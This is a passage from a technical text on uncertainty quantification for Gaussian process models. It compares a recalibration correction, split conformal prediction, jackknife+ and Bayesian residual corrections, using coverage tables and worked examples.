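The fourth step is needed because many combinations of s² and λ reach the target. The table gives results for nominal 90% intervals on two test functions with ten inputs, 450 training points and 150 test points. Each pair of figures gives the values before and after the correction, in that order.

| Function and noise term | First fit | Coverage | Mean width |
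|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, none | Maximum likelihood | 92.7% / 90.0% | 0.460 / 0.435 |
| Zhou, none | Leave-one-out error | 45.3% / 88.0% | 0.146 / 0.432 |
| Zhou, estimated | Maximum likelihood | 99.3% / 92.0% | 0.648 / 0.226 |
| Zhou, estimated | Leave-one-out error | 100% / 85.3% | 1.190 / 0.228 |
| Morokoff–Caflisch, estimated | Leave-one-out error | 98.0% / 87.3% | 0.181 / 0.058 |

The correction clearly helped when the first fit was poor, as in the second row. Averaging over the hyperparameters did not help, because with 450 points the posterior concentrated near the maximum-likelihood values. On the Zhou function, averaging gave 92.9% coverage without a noise term and 99.6% with one, and took more than four hours.

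Acharki and colleagues conclude from the Zhou results that including a noise term gives shorter intervals, even though the data had no noise. But they also switched to a smoother kernel, so the noise term may not be the reason. The corrected intervals are also puzzlingly narrow. The estimated noise variance of 0.0171 by itself makes a 90% interval 0.43 wide, almost twice the corrected width. The corrected intervals can be this narrow only if the upper-limit and lower-limit models have different centres, or if the intervals leave out the noise.

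With real data from about 1,850 gas wells, the correction lowered the coverage of 80% intervals from 92.6% to 81.0% on one validation set and from 94.1% to 83.2% on another. The mean width fell from 1.18 to 1.06. The estimated noise alone accounts for 1.03 of the remaining width, so hardly any function uncertainty was left and the intervals were almost equally wide for every well. The correction can only remove function uncertainty, so it cannot narrow the intervals below the width set by σ², even when σ² is overestimated.

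The method would also be unreliable with 20 measurements. The upper limit of a 95% interval should lie above 97.5% of the measurements, which is 19.5 of the 20, so the correction would depend on one or two residuals.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width from the ranks of the held-out errors, so it needs no assumption about their distribution. The split version works as follows:

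1. Fit the model on one part of the data and keep m points for calibration.
2. Calculate a score for each calibration point, for example the absolute error Rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)|, where μ is the fitted mean.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, with k = (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up.
4. Use μ(x∗) plus or minus this score as the interval for a new observation.

The guarantee holds if the calibration points and the new observation are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new observation's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. The probability that this score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k.

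For a 95% interval, k must be at least 0.95(m + 1) but cannot exceed m, so m must be at least 19. With 18 calibration points, k would have to be 19, and only an infinitely wide interval would have the guarantee.

With the 20 standardised residuals above, k is 0.95 × 21 = 19.95, rounded up to 20. The interval therefore extends 3.1 predictive standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 2.96 for the Gaussian multiplier. Its coverage is 20/21, or 95.2%. Taking 95% of 20 instead would select the 19th residual and give only 90.5% coverage.

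These figures are averages over calibration sets. Once a laboratory has drawn its calibration set, the coverage for new observations is a fixed number that may be higher or lower. If the scores have a continuous distribution, this number follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution across calibration sets:

| Calibration points | k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
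|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95% | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 99 | 95 | 95% | 2.2 points | 2.5% |

With 99 data points and Gaussian errors, the coverage from a fitted multiplier would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The coverage of the conformal interval varies somewhat more because the method does not use the shape of the error distribution, which is also why it works for any shape.

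### Scaling by the Bayesian standard deviation

With absolute errors as scores, the interval has the same width at every input. Dividing each error by the model's predictive standard deviation s(xᵢ) gives the interval

μ(x∗) ± R₍ₖ₎ s(x∗),

where R₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest scaled score. The guarantee still holds, because it works for any score fixed before calibration. The Bayesian model decides where the intervals are wide, and the calibration points set their overall scale.

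Average coverage is then at least 95%, but coverage at a particular input can be far lower if s(x) has the wrong shape. Exchangeability is also easy to violate. The inputs do not come from one distribution if a laboratory chooses each new sample by the model's uncertainty, as Allec and Ziatdinov did, or calibrates on old alloys and predicts new ones. The Concrete results of Zhan and colleagues are probably an example of such a violation.

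### Jackknife+ and full conformal prediction

The ordinary jackknife takes the interval width from leave-one-out errors and centres the interval on the full model's prediction. It uses every point for both fitting and calibration, but has no general guarantee of covering a new observation. Papadopoulos notes that its coverage can be extremely poor.

Jackknife+, which Barber and colleagues introduced in 2021, also uses the leave-one-out predictions at the new input x∗. Let μ₋ᵢ(x∗) be the prediction from the model fitted without point i, and let Rᵢ be that model's absolute error at point i.

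- The lower limit is the α(n + 1)-th smallest of the values μ₋ᵢ(x∗) − Rᵢ, with the rank rounded down.
- The upper limit is the (1 − α)(n + 1)-th smallest of the values μ₋ᵢ(x∗) + Rᵢ, with the rank rounded up.

If removing one point changes the prediction at x∗ a lot, the values spread out and the interval widens. For exchangeable data, coverage is at least 1 − 2α, so a nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only 90% coverage. Guaranteeing 95% requires α = 0.025 and at least 39 measurements. In practice, coverage is usually close to 1 − α, according to *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (Pion and Vazquez, 2024).

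Jackknife+ requires fitting the model n times, leaving out one measurement each time. With 100 measurements, a network that takes one minute to fit needs an hour and forty minutes. For a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, the leave-one-out predictions and their standard deviations can be computed by formula, without refitting, and each error can be scaled by its standard deviation.

Full conformal prediction uses all the data and keeps the stronger guarantee of 1 − α. It adds a candidate value for the new observation to the dataset, calculates all n + 1 scores, and keeps the candidate unless its score is among the largest. For most models, trying every possible value would be impractical. Papadopoulos makes the method efficient for a Gaussian process by showing that each score is the absolute value of a linear function of the candidate. The ranks can change only where two scores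 are equal, so a finite number of checks is enough.

The guarantee requires the method to treat the new observation exactly like the others. Learning σ², s² and the length-scales from only the n existing measurements breaks this symmetry, because the candidate does not affect the learned values. Choosing them on separate data restores the guarantee. Relearning them for every candidate also restores it, but then the efficient calculation no longer works.

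### Conformal and Bayesian corrections for Gaussian processes

Pion and Vazquez tested conformal methods on six noise-free functions, with 20 training points per input dimension and three kernel smoothness settings for each function. Jackknife+ had a lower calibration error than the plug-in model in 16 of the 18 cases. It helped most when the assumed kernel was rough and the plug-in intervals were too wide. On one function with four inputs, the error fell from 0.25 to 0.04 and the mean width of 90% intervals more than halved.

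Their December 2025 paper, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, aims for the right coverage given a single training set, whereas the conformal guarantee controls only the average coverage over datasets. Because the data have no noise, coverage for a single training set is the share of the input region, weighted by the distribution of the inputs, where the interval contains the function.

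The paper compares two corrections that each give a whole predictive distribution. The conformal correction builds a step function from the ranks of standardised leave-one-out residuals. The Bayesian correction keeps the predicted mean and fits a bell-shaped distribution with adjustable tails to the residuals. It samples the scale and tail shape from their posterior, then picks a cautious setting, such as the one whose variance is at the 90th percentile. For the 20 residuals above, with a Gaussian shape and a prior flat in the logarithm of the scale, choosing the 90th percentile would raise the multiplier from 1.51 to 1.91.

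The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over 100 repetitions. The hyperparameters came from the same data as the predictions, so the conformal guarantees did not strictly apply.

| Function and training points | Plug-in | Jackknife+ | Conformal distribution | Bayesian, 90th percentile | Bayesian, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price, 40 | 88% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
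| Branin, 40 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Hartmann, 60 | 95% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Ackley, 80 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Dixon–Price, 80 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Rosenbrock, 120 | 91% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 96% |

The conformal methods corrected both the undercoverage typical of plug-in estimates and the overcoverage on Branin, but their coverage usually ended one or two percentage points below 95%. The Bayesian correction came slightly closer to 95% or made the intervals too wide. Its coverage guarantee depends on its model of the residuals, but its intervals are always finite. The conformal distribution leaves 2.5% on each side, so its limits can be infinite with fewer than about 39 measurements.

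Jackknife+ often gave narrower intervals. On Goldstein–Price, its intervals were 1.6 times as wide as the plug-in intervals, while those from the other two methods were about four times as wide at the same coverage. Some reported widths are hard to interpret. On Branin, the Bayesian correction nearly doubled the average width while lowering coverage from 100% to 97%. The correction doesn't change the predicted mean, so a few repetitions with very large multipliers probably dominate the average width.

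### What a separate calibration set costs

The same paper measured how much is lost by splitting the data, using a six-input Hartmann function. The hyperparameters were chosen on one part of the data, and conformal predictions were made from the rest. The calibration gap is the largest difference between stated and observed proportions.

| Share used only for hyperparameters | Prediction error, 30 points | Prediction error, 120 points | Calibration gap, 30 points | Calibration gap, 120 points |
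|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all points do both jobs) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Splitting the data in half barely changed calibration but more than doubled the prediction error. Reusing all the points was the better choice here, even though it lost the formal guarantee.

Split conformal prediction sets aside data for calibration, which makes predictions less precise, especially when few points remain for training. In linear regression with 12 coefficients, independent Gaussian inputs and n training points, the average prediction variance is σ²[1 + 12/(n − 13)]. Setting aside 20 of 100 points raises the prediction standard deviation by about 2%, while setting aside 20 of 40 raises it by 37%. With 100 points, a model of this size therefore loses little precision in return for the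 coverage guarantee. With 40, jackknife+ or a multiplier from leave-one-out residuals is usually the better choice.

### Whether the noise variance still matters

Multiplying the interval widths by a single factor would correct them for any wrong positive value of σ² if function uncertainty were negligible and the noise were constant. On a small dataset, σ² also affects the fitted curve, which rescaling the intervals doesn't change, and determines how much the width varies between inputs.

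The earlier example with a quarter of the test inputs in a gap shows the second effect. The true function variance was 0.005 near the data and 0.200 in the gap, and σ² was 0.04. Each row below shows the intervals after rescaling to exactly 95% average coverage, as a very large calibration set would allow, with the fitted curve unchanged.

| Model before rescaling | Near the data | In the gap | Mean interval score |
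|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | ± 0.64, covers 99.7% | ± 0.64, covers 81% | 1.72 |
| Function variance too small (0.002 and 0.020), true σ² | ± 0.56, covers 99% | ± 0.67, covers 83% | 1.58 |
| True function variance, σ² = 0 | ± 0.39, covers 93% | ± 2.46, covers 100% | 1.98 |
| True function variance, σ² = 0.16 | ± 0.49, covers 98% | ± 0.73, covers 86% | 1.44 |
| True function variance, true σ² | ± 0.42, covers 95% | ± 0.96, covers 95% | 1.32 |

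After rescaling, a noise variance four times too large does moderate harm, while a noise variance of zero makes the intervals in the gap so wide that using one width everywhere, without the Bayesian model, would score better. When the function variance is too small, rescaling scores only slightly better than tuning σ² did (1.58 compared with 1.65), because neither correction adds the missing uncertainty specifically in the gap.

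Leave-one-out residuals can also show no sign of a collapsed noise estimate. For the ten temperature sensors, the fit with ℓ = 0.5 and σ = 0 has standardised leave-one-out residuals with a mean square of 0.82, which gives a multiplier of 0.90. The correction would narrow the interval midway between two sensors from ± 0.32 to ± 0.29. The interval for a second reading at an existing sensor would stay at ± 0, because no multiplier can widen an interval of zero width.
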